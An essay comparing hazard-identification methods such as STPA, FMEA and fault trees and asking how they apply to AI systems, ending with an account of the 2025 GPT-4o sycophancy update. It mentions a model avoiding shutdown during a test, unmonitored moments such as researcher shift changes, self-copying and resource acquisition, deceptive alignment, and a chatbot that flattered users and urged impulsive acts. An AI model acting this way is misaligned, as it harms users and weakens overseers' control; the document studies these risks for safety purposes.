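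Drawing a useful diagram takes skill. Google found this very difficult to teach in a two-day workshop, especially how much detail to include. Some new users also get stuck at the last step, building scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, both to help these users and to let reviewers check for gaps.

There are two good replies. Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to correct the diagram as they learn more, and some errors do little harm. If someone labels a command as feedback, for example, the team should still find the same problem when it looks at missing or delayed feedback. Outsiders can also inspect a diagram. A pharmacist who looked at the hospital's diagram would notice at once that the pharmacy was missing, which would be harder to spot in notes from a brainstorming session.

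### No probabilities

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that human decisions and software errors, unlike worn bearings, don't follow a known statistical pattern. They have seen project teams dismiss reasonable scenarios as extremely unlikely. Even estimates for hardware can be badly wrong. The manufacturer of one aircraft battery calculated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

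Leveson (2026) goes further and defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, instead of by probability and severity. This definition is useful for spotting a weak control, such as a nurse with 60 drafts and an old copy of each prescription, but less useful for deciding how to divide a limited budget. If two scenarios could each kill a patient, and one would probably happen every month and the other once in a century, the hospital should fix the monthly one first. STPA can identify both scenarios, and the hospital can then estimate their likelihood in its risk register, with all the doubts that apply to such estimates.

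### A list at the start

STPA has its own list, the list of losses, and whoever writes it can leave something out. Leveson and Thomas say that managers, regulators or customers may define it. If the hospital's managers added "damage to our reputation" but forgot privacy, a sheet sent to a stranger would not lead to any loss on the list.

Leveson and Thomas partly deal with this by telling analysts to record any losses they deliberately exclude. If an important unsafe control action fits none of the listed hazards, they treat it as a sign that a hazard is missing and tell analysts to revise the list. This works when someone taking part in the analysis recognises the harm, but is less likely to work for people who have no representative there, such as a relative who organises the patient's tablets.

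The losses are usually much more general than the entries on an AI developer's risk list, so leaving one out is easier to notice but also excludes more risks. Suppose a team used STPA to study AI agents that trade on financial markets. If the only loss it listed were "people die or suffer injury", the first step could exclude the panic among thousands of copies of one model, however carefully the team did the other three steps.

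## Experiments on how many hazards each method finds

An analyst can leave out a loss, a controller or a whole department. Measuring directly how often this happens with each method would require a complete list of the hazards in a system. Potts and colleagues, who compared two methods in a London clinic, point out that nobody can have such a list because people can never fully know the risks. Researchers have therefore compared a team's results with substitutes such as everything that all the teams in an experiment reported, a second team's list, or the incidents on record, though each of these comparisons can mislead.

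### Three methods, three systems and 21 students

When Abdulkhaleq and Wagner planned their experiment at the University of Stuttgart, they knew of no controlled experiment that compared FMEA or fault tree analysis with each other or with STPA. They recruited 21 students, 16 on master's courses and five in the last year of a bachelor's degree. Most had some background in software for embedded systems and little experience of safety analysis. The researchers divided them at random into three groups of seven, and every group used each method once, on a different system each time:

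| System | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train door control | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree |
| Anti-lock brakes | FMEA | Fault tree | STPA |
| Aircraft collision warning | Fault tree | STPA | FMEA |

This design is sensible because an unusually able group couldn't improve the results of just one method, and nobody analysed the same system twice. For each task, the group had two hours of training in the method, then two hours to apply it and merge its members' results into one list. The lists contained software safety requirements rather than hazards. These requirements state what the software must do to keep the system safe.

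| Method | Mean recall | Mean coverage | Median coverage | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.633 | 0.600 | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.231 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 88 |

"Recall" is the number of requirements that students reported with one method, divided by the total they reported with all three. "Coverage" is the same calculation for types of requirement, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs. (In their discussion, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner give the median coverage figures as means.) The differences in recall between the methods were statistically significant, and STPA took significantly longer than either of the other methods. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

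Recall is normally the share of existing items that a search finds, but the three average recall figures here add up to exactly 1. They would add up to more than 1 if two groups had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it only once in the total. So either no two groups reported the same requirement, which is hard to believe for a set of train doors, or the total counts duplicates separately. Either way, the figures are shares of everything the students wrote down, so they don't measure how many of the existing requirements the students found.

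The students did report more requirements with STPA. Of every 100 they reported, about 44 came from STPA, 33 from FMEA and 23 from fault trees. Some of the difference is due to time, since they spent 116 minutes on STPA and 94 on FMEA. At the same pace, 116 minutes of FMEA would have produced about 40 requirements (33 × 116 / 94), which closes most of the gap. That estimate is generous, because people tend to find the easy requirements first. The STPA groups also used almost all of their two hours, so they may have had more to add.

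The coverage figures are less convincing because the researchers sorted the requirements into types using a NASA guidebook and Leveson's own classification of control flaws. That classification comes from the theory behind STPA, so the resulting types are likely to include the things STPA users look for.

Each mean is also based on only three lists, one per system, because seven students produced each list together. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that their sample was small and that students may not represent professionals. They didn't report whether the extra requirements were important.

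### The wheel-brake comparison

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a case study of an aircraft's wheel brakes, in which Leveson and four colleagues compared STPA with ARP 4761, the recommended practice for assessing the safety of aircraft systems. ARP 4761 combines FMEA and fault trees with several other analyses. Leveson's team concluded that STPA identified hazards that ARP 4761 omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations.

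This is plausible, because FMEA is weak at analyzing software and human operators. But the team that made the comparison included the person who developed STPA, and its criteria included the roles of humans and software in each analysis, where STPA should do best. A case study of one system can't separate the quality of a method from the skill and motivation of the people using it. Such a study is better evidence that particular hazards exist, because an independent engineer can read each hazard's description and check whether it could happen.

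Both comparisons tested structured methods against each other. Neither had a group that worked without a method or from a short list of known dangers, so they offer no direct evidence on whether a structured search works better than a fixed list. Even comparisons between structured methods are uncommon. Of the 62 studies in the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single method and 12 used two.

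### Two teams in one clinic

Potts and colleagues tested whether two methods would produce similar lists of risks in a service for patients who take warfarin. If the lists differ a great deal, at least one method has missed many of the significant risks.

They held two workshops on the same day, one using SWIFT and the other using a version of FMEA adapted for healthcare. Each had five participants, who were three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and nobody attended both. The teams had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. Two of the researchers then compared the lists:

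| | SWIFT | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks identified | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other team's list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other team's list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other team's list | 33 | 42 |

The numbers of shared risks differ slightly because one team sometimes split a risk that the other recorded as a single entry.

More than half of the risks on each list had no counterpart on the other, and the teams didn't agree much better on the worst risks. The FMEA team gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. None fully matched a SWIFT entry, and seven had no match at all, including recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure that the patient understood a new dose.

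The measured overlap is uncertain for two reasons. The facilitators ran the SWIFT workshop first and could have carried ideas from it into the second, which would have made the lists more alike, so the true overlap may be even lower. Deciding whether two entries describe the same risk also requires judgement. The two researchers at first agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They settled their disagreements by discussion and added the category of partial matches.

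Potts and colleagues conclude that SWIFT seemed less effective than FMEA, which found more risks and more serious ones. This is some evidence against Card's view that the extra time FMEA takes brings no better results. But the experiment had only one workshop per method, with different people in each, so differences between the participants could easily explain the gap of 11 risks.

A comparison of another two hospital teams shows that the failures found depend heavily on who does the analysis. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), two teams from the same National Health Service trust used FMEA in 2009 to analyse the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams divided the process into similar steps and each identified 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

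Results vary so much between teams that small differences between methods are hard to interpret. A second team may well add more to a hazard list than a better method would, although none of these studies tested that directly.

### What the clinic already knew

Potts and colleagues also compared both workshops with the clinic's earlier safety work, which included critical incident investigations, staff interviews and governance board minutes. Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing a structured search with other ways of learning about hazards, and the structured methods did rather badly.

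The incident investigations had identified communication with other services, especially family doctors, as a key problem, but the workshop teams largely missed it. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood samples. Neither considered that the electronic record might disagree with the paper record that each patient carries. The FMEA team discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise, and listed only the narrower risk about explaining a new dose.

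Much of this happened because the diagram showed the tasks that the service itself controlled, while the investigations suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. Both teams searched that diagram step by step. The pharmacy was similarly missing from the invented hospital's control structure, but this case involved real teams using FMEA and SWIFT. Potts and colleagues recommend recording issues that fall outside the scope and reviewing them regularly, in case the scope needs to change.

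The comparison is somewhat unfair to the workshops, which lasted only a few hours, while the earlier work went on for much longer and could draw on actual incidents. Nine of the ten participants said they needed more time. But more time may not help a company that is working from the wrong diagram.

### Checks against recorded incidents

Incidents are a more independent test than a second team's opinion, because something demonstrably went wrong. Shebl and colleagues searched the trust's database for incidents involving the two antibiotics between January 2006 and January 2009. They found 52, of which 22 fell within the scope of the teams' analyses. Thirteen of the 22 (59%) were of a type the teams had foreseen.

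Of the nine that the teams had not foreseen, seven involved omitted doses and two involved a prescription for the wrong route (the way a drug enters the body). Omitted doses were the most commonly reported problem. A researcher who spent two weeks shadowing pharmacists found that the teams had mapped the main steps of the process correctly, so they had not missed omitted doses through ignorance of the process. In a HAZOP, applying the first guideword, "no", to "dose" would have produced "no dose", which describes the problem directly. Guidewords may therefore have an advantage, but no HAZOP team took part to show whether people would have made use of it.

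The incidents happened before the teams met, and other staff in the same trust had already reported these failures, so this was arguably an easier test than predicting future accidents. Shebl and colleagues suggest that teams work from audits and incident reports as well as their own experience. AI developers could do the same with reports from users and other companies.

The 59% is a rough figure because it is based on only 22 incidents, and reporting systems capture few of the errors that occur. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which such a system detected only about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records. An omitted dose may be easier to notice and report than a dose slightly too high for a patient's kidneys. Failures that the teams identified but that don't appear in the database may still be real.

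It is also hard to check a hazard list against catastrophes. The reported incidents that matched the teams' lists had caused minor harm or none, whereas the teams rated most of the corresponding failures between five and seven out of ten for severity. People can check a list against frequent small errors within a few years, but it may take decades for enough rare disasters to occur.

### The car that wouldn't start

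Nine of the ten people in the clinic's workshops believed their session had identified the most serious hazards. The low overlap between the two lists suggests they were too confident. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) had already tested how well people notice when a list of possible failures is incomplete.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that used fault trees for a car that fails to start. One group of students saw a tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with only three of the named branches, plus "all other problems". Everyone had to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and estimate how many delays each branch would cause. The instructions included a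 warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

The group with the full tree put an average of 7.8 delays out of 100 under "all other problems" and another 39 under starting, ignition and vandalism. A group whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8 under "all other problems". It put only roughly 16 there, about double the full-tree figure. The students attributed the remaining 31 or so to the three causes still shown on their tree.

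Slovic and colleagues report that a second study replicated the result and found that people who saw a shortened tree also judged a starting failure from any cause to be less likely. When the researchers repeated the original experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. This weakens the case for trusting a short list because experts have reviewed it.

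Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, started from the same effect and tested three possible explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Slovic and colleagues favour availability, which holds that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and that a cause missing from the page comes to mind less easily. Ambiguity would mean that people count the missing cause under another category, for instance by treating a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. Credibility would mean that they trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

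How far the result applies to a list of AI risks depends on which explanation is right. People who file a missing cause under another heading may still deal with it, but people who forget it or trust the list too much probably won't. An AI developer's list could easily lead readers to forget missing causes or trust it too much, because the company's own specialists wrote it and few readers have experience of AI catastrophes to compare it with.

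The experiment is limited evidence about hazard lists. The researchers compared the groups with each other, not with breakdown statistics, so the full tree may have led people to overestimate vandalism as much as the short tree led them to overlook it. They also asked people to divide 100 delays among causes rather than to think of missing causes. Someone who put 16 delays under "all other problems" might have named the ignition if asked what else could go wrong.

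A fixed list depends on the claim that its domains contain nearly all of the catastrophic risk, and the experiment bears most directly on that claim. Company staff who judge that claim with the list in front of them are in much the same position as the students with the shortened tree. They would probably underestimate the share of risk outside the list, even if they tried to allow for what was missing.

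### Estimating what both teams missed

People are poor at judging how many hazards a list misses, so it would help to calculate the number. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals they can't all catch. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Safety researchers can treat two teams' hazard lists as the two catches.

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another, working separately, finds 30, with 20 hazards on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the hazards in the system, its 40 hazards are two-thirds of the total, and the total is 60:

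estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together, the teams found 50 different hazards (40 + 30 − 20), leaving an estimated ten that neither team found. To reduce bias in small samples, a standard variant called the Chapman method adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. Here it gives an estimated total of 59.5 hazards.

Potts and colleagues applied the Chapman method to the clinic, counting each partial match as half a match, and estimated a total of 190 risks. The two lists together contained about 110 different risks, so the estimate implies that about 80 were on neither list. By the same estimate, SWIFT alone found roughly a third of the total.

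The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. The same method gives a total of about 260 if only full matches count, and about 150 if partial matches count as full ones. These figures are too imprecise to use as targets, but they all suggest that the two workshops together missed dozens of risks.

The calculation assumes that each team is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not the other team found it. This is rarely true when the teams have similar training, because both notice the hazards their profession teaches them to look for and miss the others. Their findings then overlap heavily even if both teams missed many hazards. Because the calculation divides by the overlap, its estimate of the total comes out too low.

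Suppose, for example, that the system with an estimated 60 hazards has another 40 of a kind that neither team knows how to recognise. The true total is then 100, but the teams still report 40 and 30 hazards with 20 in common. Their estimate is still 60, and they could not detect the error from those three numbers.

The problem remains even if both teams have some chance of finding every hazard. If 40 of 100 hazards are easy to find and 60 are hard to find, and each team finds three-quarters of the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones, each reports 36. On average, about 23 hazards will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy ones, and the estimate will be about 56 (36 × 36 / 23).

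This happened with the antibiotic teams. Their lists of 50 failures each, with 17 in common, give an estimated total of about 147, well above the 83 different failures on the two lists combined. But neither team had listed omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem, and the overlap between their lists gave no indication that both had missed it.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team studies only the software and the other only the staff, their lists will barely overlap even if each has found everything in its own area. Something similar may have happened at the clinic, where the two methods could have led the teams to look for different risks.

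An AI developer could run the same exercise by having two teams assess the same model. If both teams were machine-learning engineers who had read the same safety frameworks, a large overlap in the hazards they found might only reflect that shared reading. The estimate would be more informative if the second team included people from other backgrounds, such as nurses, market supervisors or accident investigators, and did not see the first team's list until it had finished its own.

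## Trials of open-ended identification on AI systems

Unlike the clinics, train doors and brakes in those experiments, a general-purpose AI model has no single defined use, and researchers are still learning how well the same methods work on it. Most of their trials are case studies, in which one analyst or a small team applies a method to a single system. A case study can show that a method works on AI at all and what kinds of hazards it finds, but not whether it finds more than another method would.

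### Techniques borrowed from other industries

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques from fields such as aviation, finance and nuclear power. It is written for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at least as well as people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Researchers had already adapted HAZOP, FMEA and preliminary hazard analysis to AI, and Mylius credits Dobbe with arguing for STPA in 2022.

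Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend taxonomies for finding risks. They use a taxonomy more like a set of guidewords, though it looks like a long fixed list. One of their examples sorts global catastrophes by the critical system affected, the way the harm spreads and the reason prevention fails. AI originally appeared in it only as a weapon. By combining "food chains" with "cognitive biases", Koessler and Schuett arrive at a different danger, that the food supply collapses after coming to depend entirely on AI because people trusted it too much. This danger is hard to place under any heading in the developers' frameworks.

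Researchers at Google DeepMind made a grid that pairs the technical reasons a model might pursue the wrong goal with the ways this could end in catastrophe, then filled it with published scenarios. Two of the six cells stayed empty, both for catastrophes that arise from several AI systems interacting. Analysts could use these empty cells to look for scenarios that the published ones don't cover.

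A risk taxonomy takes a lot of work to build (Google DeepMind's list of language-model risks has 23 authors), and Koessler and Schuett expect any single taxonomy to miss important risks. They advise companies to keep at least two and review them every few months.

They also recommend the fishbone method, in which a team starts from an unwanted event and keeps asking why it might happen. They apply it to a model that avoids being shut down during a test. One of their questions, which an evaluation of the model's abilities wouldn't cover, is whether there are moments when nobody is checking what the model is doing, such as a shift change between researchers.

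### Practitioners' first reactions

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews held in the summer of 2022 with 30 people who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems at six companies. One research scientist wanted to know how to find risks "that I just am currently unaware of". The interviewer then showed participants FMEA and STPA and asked how they might use each one.

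Most participants liked STPA's structure, which their own reviews lacked. They had doubts about using it on systems with no defined application, or with many, such as language models. One scientist said that a large model's functions are spread through its internal representations, so "the boundaries are not there anymore". Another had found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system, which STPA requires. Some were interested in STPA only if they first saw concrete evidence of what it delivered.

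The 30 participants reacted to diagrams in interviews of about an hour. None had to carry out an analysis, so their doubts are best read as points for later trials to check.

### A text-to-image product, examined twice

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both methods to a tool that generates images from text. The team, from McGill University and Google, first held workshops with 15 artists who used such tools and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated them. It then divided the subject into stages. The lead author carried out one FMEA and one STPA for each stage, spending 10 to 12 hours on each.

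| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters for prompts and pictures | 14 | 16 |
| A film-maker using the tool for a client's storyboard | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are probably a coincidence. The STPA of the training data covered four of six control actions, the FMEA of the film-maker's work covered three of seven steps, and the team describes most of the lists as non-exhaustive. The same person also did both analyses from the same interviews, so an idea from one could easily turn up in the other.

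Developers of text-to-image tools often filter non-English text out of the training data, and the team asked what would happen if the filter removed too much. It might delete English words that are new or that only some social groups use. The model then couldn't draw what those words describe, and artists from those groups would get a worse tool. Both methods identified this hazard, and the team knew of no public discussion of it for these tools. A standard test of picture quality would probably miss it, since its prompts are likely to be in standard English.

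STPA also identified hazards in how teams work together. For example, the staff responsible for ethical requirements might send them to the product team too late for anyone to build the necessary filters. In another case, the product team never sees what the picture filter has blocked, so it doesn't learn that the model needs correcting. A test of the finished tool could reveal a harmful picture but not either of these causes.

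Rismani and colleagues call a hazard new when they haven't seen it in the literature or the media. Company staff may have known about some of these hazards for years without publishing them, because, as the team points out, firms treat problems with their internal processes as confidential. The study also had no comparison list drawn up without a method, and nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. It is good evidence that FMEA and STPA can find unlisted hazards in an AI product, but it doesn't measure how many three thoughtful people would have found without either method.

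### Sepsis alarms, insulin and storyboards

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three kinds of AI: a simple statistical model that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a system that learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes and delivers them without a human decision, and, again, text-to-image storyboarding. Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries for each system, each with its own control diagram.

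The four steps carried over, and the search for unsafe control actions needed hardly any change, but the losses had to include things such as privacy and creativity as well as injury. The analysts also found that an AI system's place in the diagram can change. The sepsis model normally advises a doctor, who decides. If a hospital requires doctors to use the system, though, the software constrains their decisions and is in effect a controller, so the diagram would have to be redrawn even though the code hasn't changed.

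They also added a class of loss scenario that they consider unique to AI, in which the model's abilities or uses change after the analysis. The safeguards may no longer be adequate once the model is retrained or a new group starts using it. This resembles the creeping change that worries offshore safety engineers, but one update can change a model far more than an operator changes an oil platform in a year.

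Some of the hazards in this study are vague. One is that the system produces a model or output that fails its performance requirements, which is not much more useful than writing "corrosion" in an oil platform's register. The last step added detail through scenarios, such as a doctor misunderstanding the reason for an alarm and ordering the wrong test. The lead author checked the hazards against published research and with experts. This check could have revealed known hazards that the analysis had missed, but not hazards that were both absent from the literature and unknown to the experts.

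### An AI company's internal deployment

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that, unlike those systems, is part of a frontier developer's own operations, where it helps with research. The trial covered only one loss and one of 18 hazards. Mylius found human, organisational and operational causes as well as technical ones.

Mylius assumed that a threat model already existed and took the hazards from it. The trial therefore tested whether STPA finds missing pathways within a known category, and couldn't have shown whether it finds missing categories. The result for pathways is encouraging because a developer that only measured the model's abilities would have had no reason to examine how its own staff and procedures might fail. But nobody did an unstructured analysis of the same deployment for comparison, so Mylius is right to conclude only that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis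 may miss. Mylius recommends using STPA alongside capability thresholds and evaluations, partly to check what they cover.

Safety engineers can also begin from a short list when they turn to AI. Feakins and colleagues say it is unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify in a frontier system. Their worked example starts from two they chose beforehand, CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims). That is reasonable in a paper about how to structure a safety argument, but it skips the earlier step of identifying the hazards.

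### Searching by what a system can do

In 2025, Wisakanto and others proposed another starting point by adapting probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to trace chains of events that end in an accident and estimate how likely each chain is. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the adapted version uses taxonomies of a system's "aspects", such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances. Analysts work from these aspects and the system's context towards possible harms.

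The financial panic among thousands of copies of one model shows why this could help. A team might start from the affordance "can place orders on a market" and ask what could follow. One copy might sell too much, or many copies might sell at once because they share the same training and read the same news. The team would identify the panic without anyone having named it beforehand, and without knowing what any customer had bought the model for. It would work from a description of what the model can do and access, instead of the design intention that a HAZOP team needs.

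Even 20 capabilities, ten fields of knowledge and ten affordances produce 2,000 combinations (20 × 10 × 10), so analysts would have to discard most of them quickly. The taxonomy also limits the search because it can't include an ability or habit that nobody has noticed in the model, and people usually notice those by using the model.

### Open-ended red teaming

AI developers have their own discovery method, red teaming, but the term covers several activities. Koessler and Schuett note that it can mean testing a company's security with an attacker's mindset or trying to make a model produce harmful output. In either case, the testers may know fairly precisely what they are looking for. For example, before releasing GPT-4 and Claude, OpenAI and Anthropic gave an outside organization, the Alignment Research Center, early access to the models. The purpose was to evaluate whether the models could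 copy themselves and acquire resources, a risk that was already on a list.

In open-ended red teaming, testers are given time with a model but no specific danger to look for. They vary the role they play, the tools they give the model and the length of the conversation, and they record anything that surprises them. Someone then has to decide whether a surprising result could lead to harm, and repeat the test to find out how often it happens. If the result matters, the developer can write a standard evaluation for it. Open-ended testing can therefore add hazards to the fixed list, provided that testers can report results that fit no existing category.

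Testing is better than hazard analysis at finding strange behaviour. At the invented hospital, a tester might discover that the model shortens a long list of drugs to fit on one page. No diagram of the hospital would show this, and HAZOP and STPA would be unlikely to predict it. Hazard analysis is better at finding dangerous arrangements of people and machines that each behave normally, such as the one that led to the out-of-date dose. A tester who had only the model could never find that problem, because it arose on the ward.

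Software can do some of the exploring. One language model generates situations and runs conversations with the model under test, another scores the conversations, and people read those with the highest scores. This allows far more attempts than a human team could make. But the scoring model needs a description of what counts as worrying. If it covers only deception and weapons help, the drug list that fits on one page will get a low score and nobody will read it. A developer could reduce this problem by having people also read a random sample, or by instructing the scoring model to look for behaviour that is merely unusual.

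Red teaming shares several weaknesses with other tests of models. Ziosi and colleagues report that small differences in prompts can greatly change results, and that testers may have less computing power or poorer tools than later users will. Public reports of safety evaluations also often lack detail, so when a search finds nothing, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it was thorough.

### Language models as hazard analysts

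Language models could also do some of the work of hazard analysis. Mylius argues that they could take over more of it when the method is systematic, which would reduce the burden on human experts. This is plausible for STPA, because much of it consists of small, similar tasks. Given a control diagram, a model could go through each action and each of the four ways it might be unsafe, and draft the contexts in which that would happen. People would still have to agree on which losses to prevent, check the diagram and discard drafts that make no sense.

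Drafting scenarios with a model takes little effort, but people still have to read them. If a model wrote five times as many scenarios for the hospital, the staff would have five times as many to check.

Blind spots are a more serious concern. Two runs of the same model are much like two teams with identical training, so a large overlap between their lists would be weak evidence that the lists are complete. A model has also learned from published accidents and risk catalogues, so it would probably be best at finding hazards that somebody has already described. A company that asks a model to analyse the deployment of another copy of that model is also trusting the system whose behaviour is in doubt.

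One fair test would be to give a language model a description of the process that the two antibiotic teams analysed, without the incident reports, and check whether it predicts more of the recorded incidents than the teams did, particularly the omitted doses. Researchers would need to make sure the model had not been trained on the published study. They should also count false or trivial entries, because a model could predict more incidents just by listing more hazards.

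### The objection from generality

The main objection to using open-ended identification on AI systems is still the doubt practitioners raised in 2022. The established methods rely on a stated intention, a boundary or a known set of users, but a general-purpose model has no single intention, boundary or user group. On this view, analysts must either choose one use and ignore the rest or keep searching forever, and a company can't base a release decision on a search it can't finish.

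Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI blurs the line between the firm that makes a system and the firms that use it, because customers adapt a model and build it into their own products. There is no standard way to list these dependencies or say who is responsible where one firm's work meets another's. Rismani and colleagues had the same problem in their study of AI systems for sepsis, insulin and storyboards. A boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague for them to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard within it.

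They solved this by drawing the boundary around one use, the making and sharing of a storyboard. People in that setting control specific things, such as the prompt, the filter settings and the decision to publish. The usual reply to the objection is that analysts should study a deployment instead of a model, and this approach worked for the storyboard and for the internal agent. A developer runs some deployments itself, including its chat product and the agents its staff use, and knows a good deal about them.

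But a developer also sells access to customers whose uses it may never see. Each customer could analyse its own deployment and still miss the market panic. Each bank would find that its own trading agent sold sensibly in response to bad news. Only someone who looked across the deployments would see that all the agents were likely to sell together. So somebody, most naturally the developer or a regulator, must also analyse the customers as a group.

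The objection is weakest for processes that all uses share. The filter that deletes new English words runs before there are any users, and it affects all of them. The late memo about requirements is a hazard whatever the customer plans to do with the tool. Rismani and colleagues had little information about the model itself and reached these findings by studying how people prepared its data and built it into a product. A company's procedures for training, testing and releasing a model have boundaries, purposes and named people in charge, so an ordinary hazard analysis should suit them fairly well.

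Filtering by severity can also shorten the search. A team that cares only about events that could kill thousands of people can drop a line of enquiry once it is clear that the worst outcome is minor, such as a spoiled storyboard. The filter doesn't tell the team where to look, however, and small harms can add up. Koessler and Schuett warn that catastrophic risks may be intertwined with other risks, so assessing them in isolation gives an incomplete picture.

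Teams can also reuse an analysis. Suppose an insurer has the model draft claim decisions for a clerk to approve. The hospital's analysis carries over surprisingly well, since the clerk may approve a draft written before the claimant sent in new documents. A developer could publish such an analysis for every arrangement in which a person approves a model's draft, and each customer would add what is specific to its business. The danger is that copying an analysis also copies its assumptions. Rismani and colleagues caution that the results of an FMEA or STPA don't always hold in another context, and an update to the model could undermine every copy at once.

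Open-ended identification can be done in a limited amount of time. At the pace of the text-to-image study, about 11 hours per analysis, a developer could examine three stages of 20 deployments in 660 hours (3 × 20 × 11), or roughly four months of one person's time. This estimate is low because it leaves out the interviews and workshops, and because the study's analyses were sketches by one person, whereas a proper HAZOP or STPA needs several people. Even ten times as much work would take 40 person-months, which a large developer could manage.

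A fixed list does not avoid the problem either. A test of whether a model helps a novice make a weapon also assumes a particular user, set of tools and number of attempts, and the testers have to stop somewhere. The list gives them an agreed place to stop. An open-ended search also needs a stopping point, such as a set number of deployments each year or the point at which new sessions add almost nothing, and people can reasonably disagree about where it should be.

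### What remains unsolved

Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems by type, which helps separate what developers could do now from what nobody yet knows how to do. They treat the neglect of affordances, deployment settings and the ways people interact with models as a shortcoming mainly in implementation rather than theory. The trials so far support that judgement, because a handful of researchers with limited access found hazards arising from these neglected factors.

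They class three other problems separately, as challenges to traditional risk management itself. One is how to draw consistent boundaries around systems that customers reuse and combine. Another is how to find unknown risks, and risks from complex interactions in which a small change can have a very large effect. The third is how to identify events that have no precedent. STPA and the search by aspects both address parts of these problems, but neither has been used on frontier models long enough to show how much it misses.

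A team that fills in the "existing safeguard" column for a frontier model is also often unable to say how well the safeguard works, because many AI safeguards are recent and some have never had sustained use. A HAZOP team usually has years of experience with the relief valve it writes in that column.

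## What incidents and later additions show about the lists

When an AI model causes serious harm, or nearly does, anyone can compare the event with the risk list its developer was using at the time. The comparison may reveal a missing category, a missing pathway within a listed category, or a danger that the developer had described but failed to prevent. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public documentation for this comparison, although the facts of one are in doubt.

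### A chatbot that agreed too much

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. By 28 April it was withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the causes. In training, OpenAI scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to produce more replies that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

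The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for a while and were researching emotional reliance, but the company's pre-launch tests tracked neither. The company trusted the users' reactions and launched the update.

Nine days before the release, OpenAI had published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Neither its tracked nor its research categories covered this kind of harm. The gap in OpenAI's wider testing was closer to a missing pathway than a missing category. The company tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, but the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users. In this case, the user was the potential victim, and the danger could build up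 over weeks of agreeable replies, none of them alarming on its own.

The April update lasted only a few days. The evidence about GPT-4o over a longer period concerns more serious harm but is less certain. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report from October 2026, which linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. People had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. These links don't prove that the chatbot caused each death, and some of the cases also involved other AI models.

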